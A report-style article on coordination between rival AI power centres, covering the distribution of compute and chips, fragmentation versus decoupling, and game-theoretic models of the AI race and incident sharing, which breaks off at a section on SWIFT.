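# Coordination on AI between separate regional powers

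## The separate centres of AI power and the links between them

Some governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) still coordinate on some matters. Their arrangements range from a shared data format or an emergency telephone number to a treaty that limits what both sides build. Coordination is an issue because no world government sets AI policy. Several states and groups of states each set their own, but the effects cross borders through trade, the internet and copies of the AI models.

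A power centre is a state or group of states that can set its own AI policy and whose choices affect others. The United States, China and the European Union (EU) clearly qualify. India, the Gulf states, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom each have something that the larger three want. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), with eleven members, and the African Union, with fifty-five, are borderline cases because they leave lawmaking to their members and work mostly through strategies and voluntary guidance. All of them want autonomy, which is the ability to make and carry out their own decisions on AI without another's permission. This is a weaker aim than self-sufficiency, because a country can buy all its chips abroad and remain autonomous as long as no seller can use the sale to dictate what the country does with them.

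### Who holds what

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, is very unevenly spread. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates. China has a larger share of the world's AI chips by number, about 18%, but many of them are weaker types. It has three of the sixty or so largest AI data centres, according to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Companies hold most American compute,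 and five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

No single country controls the industry that makes AI chips. American firms design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, although a TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. China's main domestic alternative is Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

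The gap in models is much narrower than the gap in machines. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand, so the order is more reliable than the exact numbers. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and on Epoch AI's index of capabilities every frontier model from 2023 to about the start of 2026 was American. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

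A newer measurement gives a shorter lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's seven-month figure compares countries, while Raschka's three-month figure compares open models with closed ones, so the two are not directly comparable, but both suggest that China is months behind rather than years. The largest training runs still appear to be American. According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest estimated training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, though about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

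China reached this position with far less private money. The Next Web (2026) reported private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, excluding state funds. China leads in AI publications, citations and patent grants. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, also highlights China's protected home market and enormous production capacity. Rhodium Group concludes that only a coalition, not the United States alone, could match that scale.

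The EU's strengths are its market and its rules. Its roughly 450 million consumers give foreign developers reason to adapt their products to European law, above all the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties according to risk. But the EU is weak in compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one cluster in Indiana that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that the continent will own only about 5% of world compute in 2031. The trade insurer Atradius describes Europe as dependent on Taiwan for chip production, China for rare earths, and the United States for software, cloud services and chip design. The Netherlands is stronger in hardware supply. It accounts for 7% of world exports of AI equipment,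 according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

The remaining centres hold narrower positions. The Gulf states have energy and capital, and the financial model in *The Compute Coalition* ranks the United Arab Emirates and the United States as the best places to build a data centre, largely because projects there get running soonest. India has more than 1.4 billion people and ranks fifth, but it would rise to second if its projects were running a year sooner. A war in the Middle East that delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half would drop the Emirates to fourth, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

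South Korea and Japan matter mainly as suppliers, accounting for 6% and 3% of world trade in the goods that AI requires, according to Allianz Trade's *How AI is rewiring global trade*. South Korean firms make much of the fast memory that AI chips need, but in June 2026 the country had no publicly known major AI cluster of its own. The United Kingdom has strong research, but its best-known laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google. Within ASEAN, Singapore and Malaysia account for 7% and 4% of the trade in AI goods, which make up about two-fifths of each country's exports. African countries mostly use AI and build applications such as mobile payments. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, found that they were trying to stay neutral between the United States and China while depending on foreign investment and technology.

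### Five layers of connection

These centres connect on five layers: hardware supply, networks and software protocols, models and research, markets and rules, and crisis communication. The layers differ so much in condition that a general verdict on whether AI is "splitting" would not be very informative.

The regions depend on each other heavily, but unequally, for AI hardware. An AI chip may combine an American design, Taiwanese manufacture, Dutch machinery and Korean memory. China is the largest trader in AI goods, with 18% of the total. The hardware supply chain therefore has many chokepoints, links that many depend on and that one party can close, and American export controls already close some of them to China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply.

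Networks still connect almost everyone, because data crosses borders under the same internet addressing and routing rules, even where a government such as China's filters the content. The software closest to the chips has begun to separate. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has Chinese rivals, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes them as buggy, badly documented and unstable, which is one reason Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Rhodium Group advocates further separation, through standards for trusted networks that would give allied firms a market that excludes China.

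Models and research form the most open layer, at least in what flows from China to other countries. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) reported in November, in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, that at least sixteen companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. People and methods move less freely than model files. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

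Markets remain open to most AI products, but the rules for them are diverging. GIGA contrasts the EU's emphasis on human rights with American deregulation and China's state-led approach. At the 2025 Paris AI summit, 62 countries signed a joint statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. No general agreement lets a developer use one region's approval of an AI system in all the others.

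Crisis communication is the least developed link between the centres of AI power. Rival states have had military hotlines since Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, and the United States and China have held official talks on AI. But no standing channel lets all the powers' governments warn each other of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm.

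### Fragmentation and what resembles it

Fragmentation is the splitting of AI supply chains, technical systems or rules into parts that no longer work together. Two chip designs, agent programs or safety laws may differ greatly and still be interoperable, meaning that they can work together. A layer has fragmented when something that used to pass from one side to the other, such as a component, a message or a test certificate, can no longer be used there.

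Decoupling is a policy of deliberately cutting links between two power centres. It differs from fragmentation, which is a condition, and either can occur without the other. Engineers in two countries can produce fragmentation by building on incompatible tools, without any government ordering it. A government may also try to decouple and largely fail. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Legal trade can also work against decoupling. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick point out that American-owned data centres full of American chips rent capacity to companies that serve Chinese models worldwide. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips abroad, but the spread of American data centres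 still helps Chinese models find users.

Decentralisation means that there are many centres of AI power and that they remain connected. These two conditions are easy to confuse, because the same fear of depending on foreign AI can both create new centres and weaken the links between them. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that AI may become "multipolar", with more countries able to compete, and probably more fragmented too. In its account, governments that have come to see this dependence as dangerous are paying extra for domestic suppliers, and rising defence budgets help those suppliers grow. A fall in the stock-market value of AI companies could have a similar effect by shifting attention from the costly frontier to cheaper open models that smaller countries can afford. Chatham House calls these paths speculative. Even if they come about, the number of centres does not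 determine how well they connect. For example, a Korean model that runs on American chips and serves European customers adds a centre without cutting any links.

These governments seek "sovereignty", a political term that covers several aims. Stanford HAI treats sovereignty over infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent separately. A state could store its citizens' data at home, rent everything else from abroad and keep most of its links to other powers, but if it insisted on all five kinds of sovereignty it would lose nearly all of them.

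Diversity of rules is the mildest of the three. GIGA's survey found India, Brazil, Canada and Australia trying to balance rapid use with ethical oversight, Singapore and the Gulf states favouring light regulation, and Japan moving from stricter rules to a mixture of European and American practice. A developer can usually satisfy several such regimes at once by meeting the strictest, or by selling slightly different versions, though a small firm may decide that some markets are not worth the expense. Diversity turns into fragmentation when obeying one law means breaking another. If one region required a developer to hand over its model's parameters for inspection and another banned the handover as an illegal export, the developer could not lawfully sell the same model in both.

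### A world of separate silos

*Global Trends 2040*, a 2021 assessment by the US National Intelligence Council, includes a scenario in which the links between powers fail. "Separate Silos", the fourth of its five scenarios, describes a world of economic and security blocs around the United States, China, the EU, Russia and India, each intent on supplying and defending itself.

Nobody in the scenario plans this outcome as a whole. Job losses, trade disputes, terrorism and disease lead governments to raise barriers by the early 2030s, and security fears lead them to keep going after many economists had expected the cost to stop them. As physical trade shrinks, everyone relies more on digital links, but repeated data breaches then erode trust in those too. States that already control their networks tightly add further controls, and many that once championed an open internet build closed networks,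 until only the United States and a few close allies keep something like the old open internet. Smaller countries join a bloc for protection, and those that cannot join are cut off.

The harm is uneven. Large countries with resources and defensible borders, such as the United States and Canada, adapt best, while many developing economies lose both their import and export markets, and some come close to collapse. Consumer prices rise sharply, innovation declines without foreign talent and joint research, and nuclear weapons spread as threatened states seek to protect themselves. The Council acknowledges that the silos' economies, though less efficient, are also less vulnerable to supply disruptions, and that the largest militaries avoid fighting each other directly. A government that fears a rival's control of a chokepoint could read the scenario and decide that these advantages outweigh the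 harm.

AI plays only a small part in the scenario, helping some blocs to manage on their own, along with new energy technology and 3D printing. The scenario's account of climate change, a danger that no bloc can keep outside its borders, is a more useful comparison for AI. Joint efforts lapse, each country adapts alone, and a few experiment with altering the climate, with disastrous results. Dangerous AI could follow the same course. If a model failed badly in one silo, a closely related model might be running in another where nobody had heard of the failure, and trade barriers would do little to stop a stolen or published model file from crossing borders.

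In late 2026, the centres of AI power are far from separate, and American chips run Chinese models in data centres on several continents. But much of this connection rests on commercial habit, and each of the larger powers has reasons to want less of it. Few of them would accept a world regulator to preserve the remaining links, and they are unlikely to start trusting each other soon. The question is therefore which links can last without trust or a common authority.

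## Which kind of coordination problem each issue poses

An agreement between rival regions requires more trust when either side could gain more by breaking it. Drivers keep to the agreed side of the road without much policing, because anyone who switches alone will probably crash. A limit on weapons is harder to maintain, because a country that secretly exceeds it may gain an advantage. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, formalizes this difference.

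In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. When an agreement is an equilibrium, each side wants to keep it as long as it expects the other to. Otherwise, the agreement needs further support, such as inspections or a credible threat of retaliation.

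### Four games between two regions

In each table, region A chooses a row and region B chooses a column. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

Pure coordination is the easiest case. Suppose two regions want AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to identify themselves to foreign websites in the same format, and two formats would work equally well.

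| | B: format 1 | B: format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A: format 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A: format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so neither region has a reason to cheat once they reach one, and neither minds which one it is. They only need to talk, or one of them can announce its choice and let the other follow.

The battle of the sexes is a game named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Regions choosing a common format for AI agents face the same problem once each region's companies have built products around their own format.

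| | B: A's format | B: B's format |
|---|---|---|
| **A: A's format** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A: B's format** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both powers are better off with either common format than with none, and they will keep to whichever one they choose without enforcement. But they disagree over whose format to choose, and both may hold out so long that they have no common format for years.

In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a deer only if they all keep their positions, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Two regions might face this game when they consider requiring safety tests before a frontier model's release. Each would gladly require the tests if the other did, but would lose business by doing so alone.

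| | B: test | B: skip |
|---|---|---|
| **A: test** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A: skip** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Testing poses an assurance problem, in which each region would test if it were confident that the other would too. It is an equilibrium for both to test and also for both to skip testing, since in either case neither region gains by changing course alone. Both prefer the first outcome, but two regions that doubt each other can stay in the second indefinitely.

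The prisoner's dilemma is harsher. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI risks presented as small games, includes a case in which a defence minister negotiates with a rival state over drones that kill without human confirmation. A limit that both states could check would keep their militaries roughly level. If only one state pressed ahead, it would gain a decisive edge, and if both did, they would have an arms race.

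| | B: limit | B: build |
|---|---|---|
| **A: limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A: build** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets more by building whether or not B builds, and the same holds for B. Both therefore build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back would fail because each side would gain by breaking it. *GT-HarmBench* uses the prisoner's dilemma for capability races in general, the stag hunt for adopting safe practices, and the two coordination games for setting standards.

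Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives the example that each superpower could leave the other's spy satellites alone because an attack would bring retaliation in kind. This threat works if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other and care enough about the future. AI may weaken that condition because, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, would happen only once and end the game. In their repeated version, cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when caution brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat of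 retaliation therefore protects routine data exchanges better than promises about the final push to AGI.

### Who decides which agreement

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the American political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that in communications, states mostly knew they would all gain from common rules but disagreed about which rules to choose. Many possible agreements lay on the Pareto frontier, where no party can do better unless another does worse, and power decided which of them the states adopted. Krasner was disputing the view, often held by economists who study international agreements, that states fail to cooperate because they lack information, which better monitoring could provide.

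Krasner's cases show that the level of conflict depends on the kind of game states are playing. Allocating radio frequencies caused little trouble before the 1970s, since governments mainly wanted to avoid a result that was bad for everyone. New technologies then gave states new interests and new bargaining strength, and they began to fight over how frequencies were distributed. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, no common rules formed and the stronger states did as they pleased. Krasner thought institutions were useful, because all sides would have been worse off without them, but that they reflected power more than clever design.

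A technical committee may not settle the format for AI agents on merit alone. The region with the most widely used models can let its format spread and wait for the others to adapt, and a region with a large market can make access to it depend on following its preferred rules. The weaker region may still sign because, as in the battle of the sexes game, it prefers an agreement on the other side's terms to no agreement. It can also ask for a concession on another issue in return, which is easier in an institution that handles several issues.

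Fearon objects to sorting problems into coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas, because he thinks almost every international agreement involves both, one after the other. States first bargain over the terms, as in the battle of the sexes, and then have to enforce them against the temptation to cheat. If both sides expect an agreement to last, they have more to lose by cheating, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms. As an example of holding out, he cites a 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, who reasoned that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting enough in return. The arms race continued even though both superpowers found it costly.

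Fearon's argument supports modest, temporary agreements on AI. He observes that states often settle short-term deals quickly because they gain little by holding out for better terms. A permanent ceiling on compute would encourage states to hold out, as Dulles recommended, whereas a one-year trial of a shared incident form would not. Fearon's argument also implies that naming the game describes only the harder part of a coordination problem, since even a self-enforcing pact would need someone to propose terms that both sides could accept.

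### A model of caution and speed

The pace of frontier development is harder to classify than standards or drones. Suppose two regions each choose caution or speed, and leadership in AI is worth *V*. If only one chooses speed, it becomes the sole leader and gains *V*, and the other gains nothing. If both make the same choice, they stay equal and each gains *V*/2. Speed also risks a disaster in which each region loses *L*. The probability of disaster is *q* if one region chooses speed, *r* if both do, and zero if neither does.

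| | B: caution | B: speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A: caution** | *V*/2, *V*/2 | −*qL*, *V* − *qL* |
| **A: speed** | *V* − *qL*, −*qL* | *V*/2 − *rL*, *V*/2 − *rL* |

If A expects B to be cautious, A can expect *V*/2 from caution and *V* − *qL* from speed. A therefore chooses caution when *V*/2 ≥ *V* − *qL*, which simplifies to *qL* ≥ *V*/2. The expected damage from sprinting alone must be at least as large as the extra half of the prize that A would gain by sprinting.

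If A expects B to speed, caution gives A −*qL* and speed gives it *V*/2 − *rL*, so A speeds too if (*r* − *q*)*L* < *V*/2. The left side includes only the danger that A's own speed would add, because B creates the rest whatever A does. A government can therefore believe that racing is very dangerous and still join a race that has already begun.

When both conditions hold, the game is a stag hunt. When only the second holds, it is a prisoner's dilemma. With *V* = 100 and *L* = 1,000, small changes in the probabilities are enough to turn one into the other:

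| Payoff to a region | *q* = 0.06, *r* = 0.10 | *q* = 0.03, *r* = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 50 | 50 |
| It speeds, the other is cautious | 40 | 70 |
| It is cautious, the other speeds | −60 | −30 |
| Both speed | −50 | −20 |
| **Game** | **Stag hunt** | **Prisoner's dilemma** |

The prize, the size of the disaster and the danger added by a second racer are the same in both columns. Only the risk from one power racing alone differs, by three percentage points, and the type of game changes when that risk crosses 5%.

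Governments act on their beliefs about these probabilities, which nobody can measure to within three points. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Two governments could each pick a respectable estimate and face different games. If A believes the figures in the right-hand column, it will choose speed whatever B does. Once B sees this, its best response is also speed, so A's doubt about the danger is enough to start a race even if B believes the figures on the left and much prefers joint caution.

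Agreement about the risk would not be enough to make both regions cautious either. In the stag hunt column, a region's payoff from caution is 10 higher than its payoff from speed if the other region is cautious, and 10 lower if it is not. Each region therefore has reason to be cautious only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be cautious too.

Other values produce different games. If a second racer adds so much danger that (*r* − *q*)*L* exceeds *V*/2, a region will hold back when its rival speeds. With *q* = 0.03 and *r* = 0.10, for example, each region wants to be the only one that speeds. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest between two drivers heading straight for each other. With *q* = 0.06 and *r* = 0.12, each region does better by holding back whatever the other does, so no agreement is needed.

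### The dispute over which game the AI race is

Abraham, Kavner and Moon use a closely related model, in which the leader gets *A*, the follower gets *B*, and a cautious region has some chance *x* of finishing ahead of a fast one. Acceleration by either region imposes a shared cost *c*. They find a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c* and a stag-hunt coordination game when it is smaller. If the follower gets nothing and a cautious region never beats a fast one, this test is the same as comparing *V*/2 with *qL*. The shared cost is the same whether one region accelerates or both do, so in their model a region always does better to accelerate if the other does. They mention a higher risk when both regions race as a possible extension.

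*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, sets a different threshold for when the race becomes a stag hunt. In its model, if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of disaster reaches 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. A region's fear of losing is the usual argument for racing, but it doesn't affect this threshold because the essay defines a pause as both sides stopping, so nobody builds the system and nobody loses. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, two cautious regions still compete, only more slowly, and one eventually comes second. A treaty that only slowed both sides would therefore leave the fear of losing in place. A full halt would remove that fear for as long as it lasted, but it is a much larger demand.

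Other papers also move away from the prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a trust dilemma. It argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing, especially that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also imply that a race could bring war between great powers or loss of control over the AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lowers two payoffs in the drone table. The reward for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, since a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and the payoff from a mutual race falls from 2 to 1. Racing alone then no longer beats joint restraint. The paper adds that a country which starts racing may persuade its rival that racing is necessary, and so create the opponent it feared. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026)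 finds that shared risks which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

The opposing case rests partly on enforcement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI meets conditions under which universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, even though everyone would prefer joint restraint. No global authority can enforce a deal, developers can train models in secret, and people may not recognise a dangerous capability until someone has built it. The paper adds that leaders may see falling behind as a certain, immediate loss and disaster as only a possible future one. But it concedes that the result in formal race models depends on the parameters. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large the prize and the danger are, and whether either side could detect cheating by the other.

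Inequality between states can change the problem they face. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and ask how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe victory, before states prefer to pause. For two equal states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with little doubt about the technology, their formulas give a ratio of about 1.6, above which each state will pause if the other does. Above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. When one state is well ahead, the result is what they call subversion, in which the leader feels safe enough to pause and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. The United States and China, whose best models are some months apart, may therefore need different inducements to accept the same deal.

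Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two firms that continuously choose their speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm moves further beyond what that knowledge can handle. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At middling risk, racing and mutual pacing are both possible, and at high risk only pacing is. Faster safety research favours pacing, but a race remains possible even when that research almost keeps up with development. Delay in seeing a rival's progress makes pacing harder, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

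### How separate efforts add up

Two-player games leave out how the efforts of many regions combine, which also varies by issue. Much of what the regions could do about AI is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. Economists used to assume that the total was the sum of the contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as the lowest stretch of a sea wall sets the protection for a whole island. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. The economist Scott Barrett applied similar distinctions to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Deflecting an asteroid takes one capable country, cutting greenhouse gases depends on all countries' combined efforts, and eradicating a disease depends on the last country where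 it survives.

The way regions' contributions combine affects how tempted each region is to free-ride. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short by less for weakest-link goods than for summed goods, and by more for best-shot goods. A region that neglects its part of a weakest-link good lowers its own protection and cannot rely on others to make up for it. With a best-shot good, every region can wait for the most capable one to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and participants behaved much as predicted.

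That result is less comforting when one region cannot or will not do its part. Suppose that each of five regions has a 2% chance in a given year of letting a dangerous model escape its control, and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least one region fails is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one lax region instead has a 20% chance of failure, the overall risk rises to 1 − (0.98⁴ × 0.80), or 26%.

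If the four careful regions each halved their own risk to 1%, the overall risk would still be 23%. Reducing the lax region's risk to 2% instead would bring the total back to 9.6%. Even for purely selfish reasons, the careful regions would do better to spend money on the lax region's safeguards than on further improving their own.

Under a strict weakest-link rule, the lax region alone would determine the result. The example is closer to what economists call a weaker-link good, where the worst performer matters most but the others also affect the result. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that, for such goods, countries can design self-enforcing arrangements that leave them better off than acting separately. The result also depends on the assumption that regions fail independently. Regions that run copies of the same flawed model would tend to fail together, making failures less frequent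 but harder to contain.

### Sorting the AI issues

Most AI issues combine a game with one of these rules. The table gives a plausible classification, though several entries depend on details that governments could change.

| Issue | Game | How efforts combine | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for AI agents | Pure coordination at first, battle of the sexes later | Choices must match | Whose format to use |
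| Incident warnings | Repeated prisoner's dilemma with modest stakes | Best-shot if many can see the incident, weakest-link if only one region can | Reluctance to admit failure |
| Safety research | Free-riding | Best-shot for discoveries, summed for routine testing | Waiting for others to pay |
| Dangerous open-weight releases | Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma | Weakest-link | The least careful region |
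| Pace of frontier development | Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma, depending on beliefs | Risk rises with the most advanced model | Doubt about the danger and about the rival |

Standards are easiest to agree on early, before companies have invested in rival versions. As that investment grows, each side has more reason to insist on its own version.

Sharing incident warnings is a prisoner's dilemma. A region can hide its own failures and still receive everyone else's warnings, and disclosing those failures may embarrass it or reveal what its models can do. But the stakes of a single report are usually low and the exchange can happen many times, which are good conditions for reciprocity. Deciding what to do after a warning is a further problem. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers invest too little in preparing for failure because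 they would bear the cost and everyone would share the benefit. He also cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. He proposes that companies and governments file plans in advance, stating what they would do if a given event occurred.

Safety research is a best-shot problem when one discovery is enough. A reliable test for deception in AI models would help every region once someone published it. The United States is a likely supplier because it has by far the most compute, so other regions may contribute little. In routine testing, however, each region's work adds to the total, because models have to be checked in many languages and settings.

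A dangerous open-weight model is available everywhere once anyone releases it, so restraint by four regions achieves little if the fifth becomes a haven for developers avoiding the rules. Each region may therefore be willing to hold back only if all the others do. This is a stag hunt, and it gets harder with every additional region that can build such a model.

### Do governments want to gain, or to gain more than their rivals?

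All these games assume that a region cares only about its own payoff. Realist scholars of international relations, who stress competition for power, object that governments also compare their gains with their rivals'. A deal that benefits both sides may fail because one gains more and the other fears how its rival will use the advantage.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. We can apply the same idea to the earlier tables by subtracting from each region's payoff the other's payoff times a weight *w*. In the battle of the sexes, the region that accepts the other's format then gets 2 − 3*w*, so it prefers no common format once *w* exceeds two-thirds. A much smaller weight changes the stag hunt in the caution-or-speed model. Joint caution is worth 50 − 50*w*, while speeding against a cautious rival is worth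 40 + 60*w*, because the rival's loss now counts as a gain. Speed becomes the better choice once *w* exceeds 1/11, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

One reply is that the formula has an implausible implication. At *w* = 1, the losses from a shared disaster cancel out, so a government would be indifferent to a catastrophe as long as its rival suffered equally. But states care about relative power largely because they want to survive, so it would make little sense for them to ignore a threat to their survival because it left relative power unchanged. The objection is stronger when the danger is uncertain or the harm moderate.

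Fearon argues more generally that relative gains block an agreement only if states cannot promise not to use a new advantage to extract concessions later, and also cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the current balance between them. He complains that those who stress relative gains have rarely explained when such a division is impossible. In 1991, two other political scientists also narrowed the objection. Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter less when there are many states, because a country that refuses a good deal with one rival falls behind all the others that accept deals. Robert Powell traced the concern to situations in which states can profitably use force against each other.

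AI issues differ greatly by these tests. Neither side can do much to threaten the other over an agent format or a warning about a faulty model, and any imbalance is easy to offset elsewhere. Frontier development comes closest to meeting Fearon's conditions. If a small lead allowed a country to improve its AI faster and extend that lead, retaliation might come too late, and no side payment would restore the balance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would be so decisive, because the leader's AI could be stolen or sabotaged, or the leader could lose control of it, but a government may not want to rely on that argument.

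### Firms, voters and additional regions

Treating a region as a single player overlooks the companies that do most of its AI development. In September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of frontier AI, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Their calls show that companies as well as governments influence the choice between caution and speed, though whether companies can pause without government help is a separate question. A government might agree to be cautious and then find that its companies have more to gain from speed than the country does. Companies could also have less to gain from speed than their country does.

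Domestic politics can make a government focus on the short term. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces a four-year electoral cycle, and so may gain more from a visible lead now than from a safer position in ten years. Ministries also disagree about which problem they face. A trade department may treat an agreement on chips as pure coordination while the defence department treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, and the department that controls the negotiations determines which game the country plays.

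Additional players usually make assurance harder. In the two-region stag hunt above, each side needed at least even odds that the other would be cautious. If five regions had to hold back together, and each still required even odds that all four others would, each would need to be about 84% confident in every other region separately. Roussel and colleagues also expect more players to reduce the room for a stable pause. But bargaining can become easier, because a government that holds out for better terms may find that the others have gone ahead without it. Fearon cites the 1980s talks over the Single European Act, when France and Germany could credibly threaten to make their own arrangement whenever negotiations with Britain stalled.

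The tables treat the payoffs as fixed, but powerful regions often try to change them. A country that controls the supply of chips can offer a rival access to make caution more attractive, or cut off access to make speed less attractive. A rival that has been cut off will know it could happen again, and may start looking for another supplier before it signs anything.

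## How a link between regions becomes a means of pressure

A government can use a link as a threat only if the other side has no alternative. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that states often lack one because much of the world's money and information passes through a few centres, and that a government with authority over one of these centres can use it against everyone else who relies on it. The paper disputes a liberal view of globalization, in which trading states depend on each other about equally and so have little power to coerce one another.

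### How a network grows a hub

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because that gives them the most partners at once. Each arrival makes the popular node more attractive to the next, so a small early lead can turn it into a hub without anyone planning it. Economies of scale and the experience that the busiest firms accumulate add to this lead. Once a hub exists, leaving it is a coordination problem with thousands of participants, because a better service is of little use to a bank until other banks have switched too.

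Farrell and Newman describe two ways to exploit a hub. In the chokepoint effect, a government cuts a rival off from the hub or penalizes the rival for using it. In the panopticon effect, a government reads the information that passes through it. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch every inmate.

To use a hub to watch other countries or cut them off, a government needs jurisdiction over it, and laws and agencies that can make the companies running it obey. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States had these for internet surveillance. It could compel technology firms to hand over foreigners' data, and Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, called this surveillance "a home game for us". It had few legal means of making the same firms shut other countries out, and successive administrations thought that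 an open internet served American interests. Washington therefore used the internet extensively for surveillance but rarely to cut countries off, and in 2016 it gave up its contractual hold over internet naming. In finance, the EU has a hub on its territory but lacks the unified institutions to make much use of it alone.

### The banks that lost SWIFT

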